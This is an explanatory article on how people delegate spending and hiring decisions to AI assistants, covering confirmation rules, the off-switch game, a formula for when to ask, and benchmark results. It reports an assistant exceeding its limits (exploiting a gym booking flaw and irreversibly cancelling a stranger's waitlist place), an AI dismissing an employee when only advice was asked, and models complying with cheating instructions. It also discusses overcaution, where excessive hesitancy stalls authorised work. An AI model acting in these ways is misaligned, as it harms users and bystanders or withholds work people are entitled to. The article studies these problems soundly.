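# Confirming decisions with an AI assistant, and how delegated approval of spending and hiring should work

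## What it means to delegate a decision and keep the right to approve it

Delegation means letting someone else decide or act on one's behalf, as when an owner lets the office manager order supplies or a family lets one relative book the holiday. People who delegate seldom hand over everything. They often keep a right of approval, so the delegate looks at the options, compares prices and fills in the forms, but no money is spent until someone with the authority to approve it does so. Firms do this with signatures, purchase orders and spending limits. They do it for hiring as well as purchasing, since a job offer usually commits an employer to far more money than an order for desks.

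The delegate can now also be software. An *AI assistant* is an AI system that can answer questions and take actions with tools, such as placing an order. During 2026, several large companies gave their assistants the ability to make payments. A small firm may have relied for years on an unwritten understanding of what the office manager can buy without asking. An AI assistant lacks that understanding unless someone supplies it, so the firm needs to state the rules explicitly.

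### One grocery order

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to order her household's groceries for delivery every Sunday so that she doesn't have to think about them. Dana is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom someone else makes a decision and whom that decision binds. The assistant is her *delegate*, a person or AI assistant with permission to act for the principal. It matters that the assistant's decisions bind Dana, because if it orders twelve kilos of lentils, she receives them and has to pay for them.

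Dana's instruction is to order the usual things from the usual shop, up to $150 a week. This is a *standing permission*, authority that a principal gives in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. She does not need to see next Sunday's basket.

Then one week Dana has guests coming and the basket comes to $210. The assistant doesn't have permission to spend that much, so it shows her the shop, the items and the total, and waits for her answer. Her yes is a *confirmation*, which is an approver's yes to one specified action before the delegate takes it. Her remark on Thursday that they should get something nice in for the guests was not a confirmation, because nobody had shown her a particular order. Her yes to $210 also doesn't cover the order if the total has risen to $260 by checkout.

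An *approver* is a person entitled to say yes or no to a proposed action for the principal. Dana is both principal and approver, but she could tell the assistant to accept her husband's yes as well. He would then also be an approver, and she would still be the principal. In a firm, the principal and the approver are nearly always different, because a person has to give approval on the company's behalf.

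A standing permission can be narrow enough to look like a confirmation. *The Next AI Frontier*, a note by payments lawyers at the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of telling an assistant to buy two tickets for a named concert at up to $400 each. Lawyers call this express authority, and they call the looser kind, as in a regular weekly grocery order, implied authority. The ticket instruction is a very narrow standing permission, even though it covers a single purchase and names a price, because the assistant chooses the seats and the seller without the user having seen either.

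Payment systems have begun to record this difference. The same lawyers describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for proving what a user authorised, which produces two kinds of signed record. An "Intent Mandate" holds the user's instructions to the assistant, and a "Cart Mandate" holds the specific purchase. A Cart Mandate can arise when the user expressly approves the cart or when the assistant completes the purchase within its existing instructions. Only the express approval is a confirmation, so a Cart Mandate on file does not prove that a person looked at the cart.

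### The four steps of a decision

Dana's order looks like one event, but several things happen in it, and different people can do them. The standard way of taking a decision apart comes from two economists. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide it into four steps, given here in plain words with their terms in brackets:

1. Proposing (initiation): someone works up a proposal for using resources or for making a contract.
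2. Approving (ratification): someone chooses which proposals will go ahead.
3. Carrying out (implementation): someone executes the approved proposal.
4. Monitoring (also their word): someone measures how well the people making decisions have done, and rewards them accordingly.

On the Sunday with guests, the assistant proposes the basket, Dana approves it, the assistant checks out, and Dana looks over the delivery and the card statement.

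Calling the approving step "ratification" can mislead, because the word has a different meaning in agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf. There, *ratification* is a principal's acceptance, after the fact, of an act that someone did without authority. If the assistant had placed the $210 order without asking, and Dana had found out on Monday and decided to stand by it, she would have ratified it in the legal sense. From here on, "ratification" has only that legal meaning, and the second step is called "approval".

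It is also easy to confuse approving a decision with carrying it out. OpenAI warns users of its new payment feature that approving a payment does not necessarily mean the shop has received an order, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The customer still has to check for the retailer's confirmation.

Fama and Jensen group the steps in pairs. Proposing and carrying out, which usually fall to the same people, make up "decision management". Approving and monitoring make up "decision control". Their central claim is that when the people managing decisions do not bear a major share of the resulting gains and losses, organisations survive partly by keeping management and control apart, so that nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. One person can still manage some decisions and control others.

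Whether to separate managing decisions from controlling them depends on who has the relevant knowledge, some of which is hard to pass from one person to another. When one or two people have it, as in most small businesses, Fama and Jensen think it efficient to let them both manage and control. The safeguard is that they are typically the owners, or close to them, and lose their own money when they choose badly. When the knowledge is spread across many people, it is more efficient to let those who have it propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Size is only a rough guide to which case applies. A research university can be small and still have its knowledge spread among faculty and administrators, while a mutual fund with very large assets may depend on a few people.

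They also mention a case they regard as unusual, in which one or a few owners bear the gains and losses but leave the management of decisions to others. The owners can then keep direct control by approving and monitoring the important decisions themselves. Dana's household fits that description, and any small firm whose owner no longer does the buying roughly fits it too.

Fama and Jensen were writing about people with conflicting interests. Their broad argument is about which forms of organisation last, and it doesn't establish how many purchases a particular firm should approve. Still, the condition that makes separate approval valuable holds at least as strongly for an AI assistant as for an employee, because the assistant bears none of the loss from a bad order. The reason for wanting control may differ, since an assistant can buy the wrong thing by mistake, with no interest of its own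 in the purchase. Monitoring also differs, because the principal has no bonus to withhold but can narrow or revoke the assistant's standing permission.

### Within limits, ask first, or act and report

Most arrangements between a principal and a delegate come down to when the principal's yes arrives.

A delegate who *acts within limits* already has approval for any decision inside those limits. Dana's $150 rule works this way. Google offers something close to it in Gemini, its AI assistant. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* says users can set a hard spending cap before Gemini shops. They can also specify what to buy and which shops to search, according to *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

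A delegate who *asks first* needs new approval for each action. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's assistants pay by card, works this way for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what the user authorised. Business Standard's *Cashfree makes its checkout readable for AI agents to speed up payments* reports that Cashfree, an Indian payments company, has built a checkout that assistants can work through but where the customer approves the final payment.

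Under *act and report*, the delegate uses its own judgement and tells the principal afterwards. Dana might say, "Get whatever the kitchen needs, and send me a note on Monday." The delegate still needs a standing permission with wide limits to do this. Without one, the Monday note is a request for ratification. The principal gives up any say over the individual purchase before it happens, so nearly all the remaining control lies in monitoring.

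*Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new Google Wallet page that lists everything a user has bought through Gemini. The list provides the reporting part of act and report, but the page is not a pure case of it, because it also shows the budget, the permitted shops and whether the user has confirmed for purchases still under way. TecnoAndroid points out that Google Wallet does not handle refunds, so a user who spots a mistake on the page has to take it up with the seller or the bank.

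One delegate can work under all three arrangements at once. Dana's assistant might order the usual basket within its limit, ask about anything over $150, and mention that it swapped one brand of oat milk for another. The mix can change over time. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period. ChatGPT Wallet would then act within limits instead of asking first. That would fit a wider move from asking a person about every action towards automatic checks.

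### What AI assistants can buy, book and pay for

By November 2026 the products on sale could handle ordinary errands, mostly for households and mostly in North America.

Meta released Muse in September. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as doing those things on the user's behalf. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's third-quarter earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had started using Muse. Shopping was the most common use, at an average of $200 a purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. These are the company's own numbers, and the average doesn't show how often people let Muse buy anything.

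Gemini can telephone a garage and book a service appointment, or find a phone charger, apply a discount code and pay. Google made this task mode free in six countries on 17 November, though it can call businesses only in the United States, and not in every state. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, also reports Google's admission that the assistant still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Delta, United Airlines and Amazon bar AI assistants from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

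So far, companies have announced more of these tools for businesses than they have released. Mastercard has said that AI assistants will be able to buy services for a firm, and Fortune (2026) reports its example of a coffee shop that authorises an assistant to buy web services and advertising for a launch. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two companies plan spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, and that business invoices are a possible later use.

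In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2026), thinks business buying may reach scale before consumer buying because the parties already know each other and have commercial rules in place. Forestell adds that the vast majority of deployments to date still keep a human in the loop. Visa sells the payment infrastructure for these purchases, so the forecast calls for some skepticism. The claim about humans in the loop is easier to believe because it does little to help Visa's sales.

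### The firm in the worked examples

All the worked examples use one invented firm, and its figures are invented too. The firm has 40 staff and makes 3,000 purchases a year, worth $1.2 million in total. The owner, a finance manager, an office manager and an AI assistant play a part in its spending.

| Size of purchase | Purchases a year | Total value | Average | Share of purchases | Share of value |
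|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 2,400 | $192,000 | $80 | 80% | 16% |
| $200 to under $2,000 | 500 | $350,000 | $700 | 16.7% | 29% |
| $2,000 to under $10,000 | 90 | $360,000 | $4,000 | 3% | 30% |
| $10,000 or more | 10 | $298,000 | $29,800 | 0.3% | 25% |
| All | 3,000 | $1,200,000 | $400 | 100% | 100% |

The firm is the principal in each of these purchases, and the owner bears the loss when one goes wrong. The AI assistant can only be a delegate. The three people can be delegates for some purchases and approvers for others, depending on the limits the firm sets.

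Over 250 working days, 3,000 purchases a year come to 12 a day. An owner who confirmed each one would be answering questions throughout the day, many of them about $80 orders that the office manager understands better. If the owner confirmed only purchases of $2,000 or more, they would get 100 requests a year, about two a week, covering $658,000, or 55 per cent of the money. The other 2,900 purchases, worth $542,000, would need a different approver or a standing permission.

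## Why a person may want to be asked first

Dana and the owner of the 40-person firm would both want to be asked about some purchases, but not every one. They know things the assistant doesn't, and they or somebody else will have to live with the result. Experiments also suggest that people like to make the final decision even when it earns them nothing.

### What the principal knows

Dana knows that one of her guests is allergic to nuts. The assistant has her order history and her budget, but nobody has told it about the allergy, so it puts satay sauce in the basket. If it shows her the basket before paying, she can take the sauce out.

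*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates the value of checking with a person before acting. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to allow it or stop it. The paper examines when a machine would have a reason to let people turn it off, but the mathematics applies equally well to an assistant that could ask before it buys something.

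An action has some value U to the human, which is positive if it helps her and negative if it hurts her. Doing nothing is worth zero. An assistant that doesn't ask has to go by the average value, E[U], so the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and otherwise do nothing. This is worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero. If the assistant asks, and the human knows U and answers sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. Asking is therefore never worse on average, as long as it has no drawbacks of its own, and it is strictly better whenever the action might either help or hurt her.

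Suppose the firm's assistant finds a discount on a year's software licence, with no refunds. There is a 90 per cent chance that the licence is worth $100 more to the firm than it costs, and a 10 per cent chance that the firm is about to drop the software and would lose $500. The owner knows whether the firm is about to drop it. If the assistant buys without asking, the firm gains $40 on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500). If it asks, the owner approves the purchase only if the firm is keeping the software, and the firm gains $90 on average (0.9 × $100). Asking therefore gains the firm an extra $50 on average, which is the expected loss that the owner prevents.

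Asking first only helps if the owner tends to give the right answer. If the owner is wrong with probability e, whether by stopping a good purchase or approving a bad one, asking is worth $90 − $140e. That beats buying without asking as long as the owner is wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. There is much less room for error when the assistant has good reason to be confident. If the licence had a 99 per cent chance of being a good buy, asking an owner who was wrong even 5 per cent of the time would leave the firm slightly worse off than buying without asking.

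| Chance that the licence is a good buy | Buy without asking | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $90 | $76 |
| 99% | $94 | $99 | $88.60 |

If an owner approves everything, asking gives the firm the same result as not asking, but takes longer. Asking also has to be cheap. When a purchase has a 90 per cent chance of being good, asking even an owner who always judges correctly isn't worthwhile if it costs the firm more than $50, perhaps because a discount expires while the assistant waits. At 99 per cent, the limit is $5.

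Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for an assistant whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

Gain from asking = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done on its own. The first term is large when the assistant is very unsure and the human's answers closely follow the value of the action. The second term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the assistant at random. The paper's example of the second term being larger is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is well specified and the toddler doesn't understand it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

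Later work on the same game keeps this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too uncertain about what the human wants will defer so often that it's of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Another limitation of the model is that the robot can learn more only from the human's answer. A real office assistant could check the firm's software list or read last month's email about switching suppliers, and every fact it can look up makes the question less useful.

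*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that even a good assistant will ask at the right moments. If a principal says "give Sarah a bonus", a payroll system needs to know which Sarah, how much and why, and an assistant that fills in the blanks has made those decisions for its principal. Yet common tests of AI assistants score whether they finish the task, so a lucky guess gets full marks while a pause to ask can count as a failure. The paper cites work by Kapoor and colleagues on tests of web assistants that give zero both to an assistant that declines to proceed and to one that leaks the user's credit card. Developers who train and choose assistants on such scores will tend to get assistants that proceed without asking. A principal who wants to be asked should therefore make asking a rule and not leave it to the assistant's judgement.

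### Acts that can't be undone or that fall on others

A person may want to be asked before an assistant does something irreversible, such as sending an email or booking a non-refundable flight, because that is their only chance to prevent the harm. When a mistake can be reversed, such as buying a toaster that can be returned, it may be enough to hear about it afterwards. In a task with many steps, an early mistake can cause further damage because the assistant builds its later steps on it.

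An assistant may also harm someone who never agreed to deal with it, even on a small errand, as a case from Melbourne shows. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* credits the original report to Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, which published it on 10 August 2026.

A man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular morning gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on his computer and online. According to BusinessToday's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*, the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It cancelled the first person's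 place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he told the assistant to put that person back, it replied that it couldn't.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), responded the next day. It said the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the assistant couldn't reverse it. It advised people to review and approve what their assistants do, particularly when those actions may involve other users or other companies' services.

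Whether asking would have helped depends on the question. If the assistant had asked, "Shall I move you up the list?", Andrew would presumably have said yes, since he had just raised the idea himself. The assistant needed to tell him that moving up meant cancelling somebody else's place. He would probably then have refused, since he tried to undo the cancellation.

The case also shows a gap in the off-switch argument, which counts only what the action is worth to the principal. The stranger's loss counts only if Andrew cares about it. Someone less scrupulous could have approved the cancellation, which would have been just as unfair to the stranger. A confirmation protects outsiders only as far as the approver is willing to protect them, so some actions have to be off limits no matter who approves them. In this case, the gym's software should have blocked the cancellation.

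Decisions about staff are the clearest example in a firm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian highlight a failure, catalogued by Microsoft's security testers, in which an AI personnel assistant dismisses an employee after someone asked it only for advice on managing poor performance. Even if the firm reinstates the employee the next morning, the employee will still have been told they were dismissed.

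### Who answers for the decision

Nobody seems to have been charged over the gym booking. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* lists three Australian computer offences that cover this kind of conduct, and all three require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked for a place in a class. If the assistant had shown him the cancellation and he had approved it, he would have known what the assistant was about to do, and he would have found it much harder to say that the cancellation wasn't his doing.

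A person who wants to behave well has reason to want to know what an assistant is about to do for them, though someone who would like to profit from something shady may prefer not to know. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their participants rolled a die in private and earned as many US cents as the number they reported. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earns 60.

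In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people gave the machine its instructions. In the second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and the honesty rates were very similar.

| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
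|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the drop by the guilt people feel when they cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie, so they can avoid feeling like a liar. Many business instructions, such as "get the price down" and "fill the post by Friday", also specify a result but not the method.

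A confirmation would make the dishonesty harder to ignore, because the person would have to see a rolled two reported as a six and approve it. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't test confirmations. The closest comparison is the group that had to spell out every report, which was far more honest than the people with the dial but less honest than those who reported for themselves. Making people look at the act probably makes them more honest, but probably not as honest as they would be if they reported for themselves.

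The third study compared machines with human delegates. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others received instructions to carry out. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human delegates refused, even though complying would have earned them more, while the machines overwhelmingly did as instructed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

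The models in this study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also just a few cents. Still, a firm that replaces an office manager with an assistant may lose an unwritten check, because the manager could always refuse an instruction. If the assistant won't object, the objection has to come from someone who sees the proposal.

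This reason for asking has a limit, because an approver who is willing to cheat will confirm the cheating, and one who doesn't read the request takes responsibility on paper without making a decision.

### Control for its own sake

So far, the reasons for asking have all been about getting a better or more honest result. Some people would want to be asked even if the result were the same.

It's hard to show that people value making a decision for its own sake, because someone who keeps a decision may simply expect to make it better than a delegate would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate these motives. Participants in the role of principal could keep a decision or hand it to another participant, and they stated the least effort the other person would have to put in before they would hand it over. At that level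 of effort, keeping the decision and giving it away were equally attractive to them. The researchers then turned both options into lotteries, each with the same chances and payoffs as the original option but no decision to make, and measured how much the participants valued each one. If participants had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most put a higher value on the lottery that matched giving the decision away, which means they had been passing up money to stay in charge.

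If a firm's owner enjoys approving decisions, that is a reason to ask them first. But they may also insist on approving decisions long after it has stopped being worthwhile, because they mistake their enjoyment for prudence.

Even a little control may be enough, though. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. It made little difference how much they could change the forecasts.

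The study was about forecasts, so it doesn't directly show how people would treat an assistant that spends their money. If the result also applies to spending, an owner who can veto a few purchases may be as comfortable with the assistant as one who can veto hundreds.

### Reasons to be left alone

Dana set up the Sunday order so that she wouldn't have to think about groceries. A weekly question about the basket would take her only a minute or two, but it would make her think about them again. She would also have to be reachable. If the assistant asks while she is on a plane, her groceries won't be delivered, and if it is asking about concert tickets, they may sell out before she lands.

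The assistant may also be better at the decision. It can compare forty suppliers of printer paper, which the owner won't do. In the off-switch model, once a machine knows exactly what the human wants, waiting for her answer is best only if she never answers wrongly. People aren't always good at judging when a machine would decide better. Dietvorst and colleagues started from the observation that people often abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make a mistake, even though such models consistently do better than human forecasters.

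The assistant has to be right about how much it knows, and an overconfident one most needs a person to stop it. But making it more hesitant than its knowledge warrants also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with exaggerated doubts is more willing to defer but produces less value for the human. They also found that the loss gets steeper as the number of options grows, which is a concern in shopping, where there are many options.

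Forced pauses can also hinder work that somebody has already authorised. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a system that blocks an assistant's next step until it has the information and authority it needs. Across 144 scenarios and seven families of AI models, the system stopped 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. On properly authorised tasks, it scored between 75 and 92 per cent for usability. They were testing their own design and call the evaluation preliminary, but at the lower end of the usability range the interruptions would be hard to ignore.

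### What users say they want

Surveys suggest that most people like help with shopping but are much less keen to let an AI assistant make the purchase. Mastercard's *Encoding trust*, published in May 2026, cites an Accenture survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which only 9 per cent were open to an AI assistant that buys things independently, even within limits they had set. Mastercard's own research suggests that more than two thirds of consumers don't yet trust such assistants.

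Mastercard has an interest in these numbers because it sells payment technology that records what a user has permitted, and the report presents that kind of technology as the solution to the lack of trust. What people say in a survey may also differ from what they do when a product is free and on their phone. Meta's figures for Muse don't show whether it does, because they don't include how many users let Muse buy anything without their final approval.

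*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. People wanted more automation when they trusted the assistant, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automating the task would make their lives less fulfilling. That fits Mastercard's expectation that people will hand over insurance renewals and the regular grocery shop well before luxury purchases, where choosing is part of the pleasure. In their written answers, many favoured letting the assistant do most of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final say.

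These answers are about imagined assistants. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a real one, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks and then rated how much they wanted it to seek approval before acting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor. The averages for the other four tasks, which were finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, were between 2.40 and 2.85.

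The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet it had the lowest score. The assistant only named the file to submit, and the student could look at it before doing anything. The email, by contrast, went to another person and couldn't be recalled. All 20 students said that sending it without asking was the riskiest part of that task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", the feeling that an assistant did something competently but should have asked permission first.

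The students had told the assistant to send the email. One of them admitted this but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because the student might have wanted to add or leave out some context. In the terms used for Dana's groceries, the students had given a standing permission and then found they wanted a confirmation.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude only that high stakes alone weren't enough to make people want to be asked. They don't claim to know whether people react to the act being irreversible, visible to others or something else, because they studied only twenty technically minded students at one university, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once.

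The same students gave the assistant 4.30 out of 5 for its potential to save them time, and none ruled out using it. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers suggest letting users set a separate rule for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. They also warn that people faced with too many settings may give up and choose something far too loose or far too strict.

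## Deciding which actions need a yes

The simplest way for a principal to decide which actions need their approval is to compare the burden of asking with the loss that asking is likely to prevent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked this way. It read a Microsoft Outlook user's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar.

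LookOut estimated from the text of each message how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and draft the appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted the appointment and another if they didn't, and the program chose the option with the highest value on average. Going ahead is best for a user who wants the appointment and worst for one who doesn't, while asking takes a little of the user's time in either case. LookOut therefore did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling, and went ahead when it was high. Users could change the two cut-off points.

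### When a question pays for itself

The same reasoning works for a purchase. Suppose the firm's assistant has chosen something to buy. The choice is wrong with probability q, in which case the firm loses L. An approver who sees the proposal stops a wrong purchase with probability c, the *catch rate*, and each question uses approver time worth k.

If the assistant buys without asking, the firm loses qL on average. If it asks, the firm loses k, plus q(1 − c)L from the wrong purchases that the approver lets through. Asking is cheaper when

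q × c × L > k

The assistant should ask when the chance that the action is wrong, times the catch rate, times the loss if it is wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. For the software licence in the off-switch example, this product is 0.1 × 1 × $500 = $50, the same limit as before.

Suppose the assistant gets 2 per cent of purchases wrong, and each question takes two minutes of an approver whose time costs $60 an hour, so asking costs $2. Asking breaks even at a possible loss of $100 if the approver catches every mistake, and at $200 if they catch half.

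| Share of purchases that are wrong | Break-even loss if the approver catches every mistake | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $400 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $40 | $80 | $400 |
| 10% | $20 | $40 | $200 |

The firm makes 2,400 purchases under $200 a year, averaging $80 each. Asking about all of them would take $4,800 worth of attention. Even if the firm lost the full price of every wrong purchase, an approver who caught every mistake would save it only $3,840, and one who caught half would save $1,920. But asking about the 500 purchases between $200 and $2,000 would cost $1,000 and save $3,500 if the approver caught half the mistakes.

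The possible loss can be smaller or larger than the price. If the assistant orders the wrong chair and the shop will take it back, the firm may lose only $30 for collection, while a $15-a-month subscription that nobody notices for three years costs $540. The error rate also depends on the task. An assistant may be almost perfect at reordering toner but poor at choosing a venue for the staff party.

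Sometimes the assistant should drop an idea without mentioning it. Suppose it notices a discount on desk lamps, and buying them would gain the firm $20 if the owner wants them and lose it $50 if not. If asking costs the firm $2 and the owner always answers correctly, the assistant should buy the lamps when it is more than 96 per cent sure that the owner wants them, ask when it is between 10 and 96 per cent sure, and drop the idea when it is less sure than that.

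The cost of a question depends on when the assistant asks it. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work. He measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to their calendars, and LookOut used the results to delay its offers. The firm's assistant could save its non-urgent questions and ask the owner all of them at four o'clock. If that cut the cost of each question to 50 cents, the break-even loss at a 50 per cent catch rate would fall from $200 to $50.

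### What the calculation leaves out

Asking can also delay a purchase or lead the approver to refuse a good one. Both costs fit into the formula:

q × c × L > k + d + (1 − q) × r × B

Here d is the average cost of the delay, r is the share of good purchases that the approver refuses, and B is how much more a good purchase is worth to the firm than it costs. Suppose the delay costs $1 on average and the approver refuses 3 per cent of good purchases, each worth $50 more than it costs. With the 2 per cent error rate and the 50 per cent catch rate, the break-even loss rises from $200 to about $447.

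Other losses have no obvious price. The assistant might send one customer's details to another, or tell a job candidate they got the job when they didn't. The firm could make up a dollar figure for the candidate's distress, but the answer would depend entirely on that figure. It is better to list such actions and require a yes for each, regardless of the calculation.

The formula also doesn't account for how questions affect each other. An approver who has already answered thirty questions that day may read the next one less carefully, so adding a worthwhile question can lower the catch rate for the others.

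### Four features that should change the answer

People at the firm won't estimate q and L for each order, so they need features of an action that they can recognise in advance. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests AI models on four such features. (Pochampally also led the study of students using OpenClaw.) It has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some background and one proposed action. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, 12 for each feature, and the two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature.

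*Scope* is whether the user asked for this action or for something narrower. In one pair, the assistant proposes the same calendar change after a request to move a meeting and after a request only to look for clashes. Scope affects the chance that an action is wrong, because an owner who says "find out what new chairs would cost" may well not want chairs yet.

*Stakes* are how much harm a mistake would do. *Reversibility* is how much of that harm can be undone once somebody notices the mistake. If an assistant moves a picture to the Trash, the user has 30 days to restore it, but nobody can restore it if the assistant deletes it permanently.

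*Visibility* is whether other people will see the result. A draft with the wrong price is harmless until it reaches a customer, and a later correction doesn't make the customer forget the mistake. Much of this harm is to the firm's reputation, so it is easy to miss when estimating L.

Pochampally gave the scenarios to ten models from five families, five times each, and compared how often they chose to act in the two halves of each pair.

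| What changed within the pair | Effect on how often the models chose to act |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for this action | Fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points |
| A mistake would cost more | Fell by 0 to 65.0 points |
| The action was irreversible | Fell by 16.7 to 63.3 points |
| Other people would see the result | Between a fall of 16.7 points and a rise of 1.7 |

The models treated scope as close to a strict limit. Three human annotators who labelled the same scenarios were more lenient. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the share of their votes for going ahead fell from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent, but a majority still voted to go ahead in 8 of the 12 cases.

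Whether outsiders would see an action made almost no difference to whether the models asked for approval. This is a concern because students in the OpenClaw study most wanted to be asked about emails to other people. A firm that cares about what outsiders see should say so in its instructions to the assistant.

The figures for stakes and reversibility are less reliable. A review found that 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. With those 13 excluded, the effect of higher stakes shrank from 41.7 points to 12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but grew to 100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for each feature also come from only three families of scenarios.

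### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

An assistant may ask a question because it lacks a fact ("Which of these two files do you mean?") or because it has all the facts but lacks permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). Pochampally scores the two kinds of question as separate responses, alongside acting and refusing, because they call for different remedies. A better search of the firm's records might make the first question unnecessary, but searching can't give the assistant permission to delete a file.

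The difference also affects what an answer authorises. If the assistant asks what size of whiteboard the office manager wants and the manager replies "the large one", the assistant learns the size but still doesn't know whether the manager has seen the $640 price.

Questions that mix the two cause trouble even when the user says yes. In a follow-up test, whenever a model stopped to ask something, Pochampally's software told it to go ahead with that action, always in the same words. The model acted after 117 of 120 plain requests for permission, but after only 75 per cent of the questions that mixed permission with a request for information, 65 per cent of those that offered an alternative and 33.3 per cent of those about timing. The rates were lower because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Shall I send it now or on Monday?"

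### How well AI models judge when to ask

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's criticism of common tests suggests that assistants will ask too rarely. DelegationBench allows a more direct check. Its reference answers come from the three annotators, all computer science students with experience of AI. At least two agreed on 149 of the 156 scenarios, but all three agreed on only 79. The models matched the majority answer 50.6 to 73.4 per cent of the time. When Pochampally compared each annotator with the other two, they agreed 73.8 to 79.8 per cent of the time, so the best model matched the majority almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

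The models differed mainly in how often they acted when the annotators would have held back. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 54.8 per cent of those scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20.2 per cent. But Flash-Lite more often held back when the annotators would have acted, in 29 per cent of those scenarios compared with 19.4 per cent for Sol.

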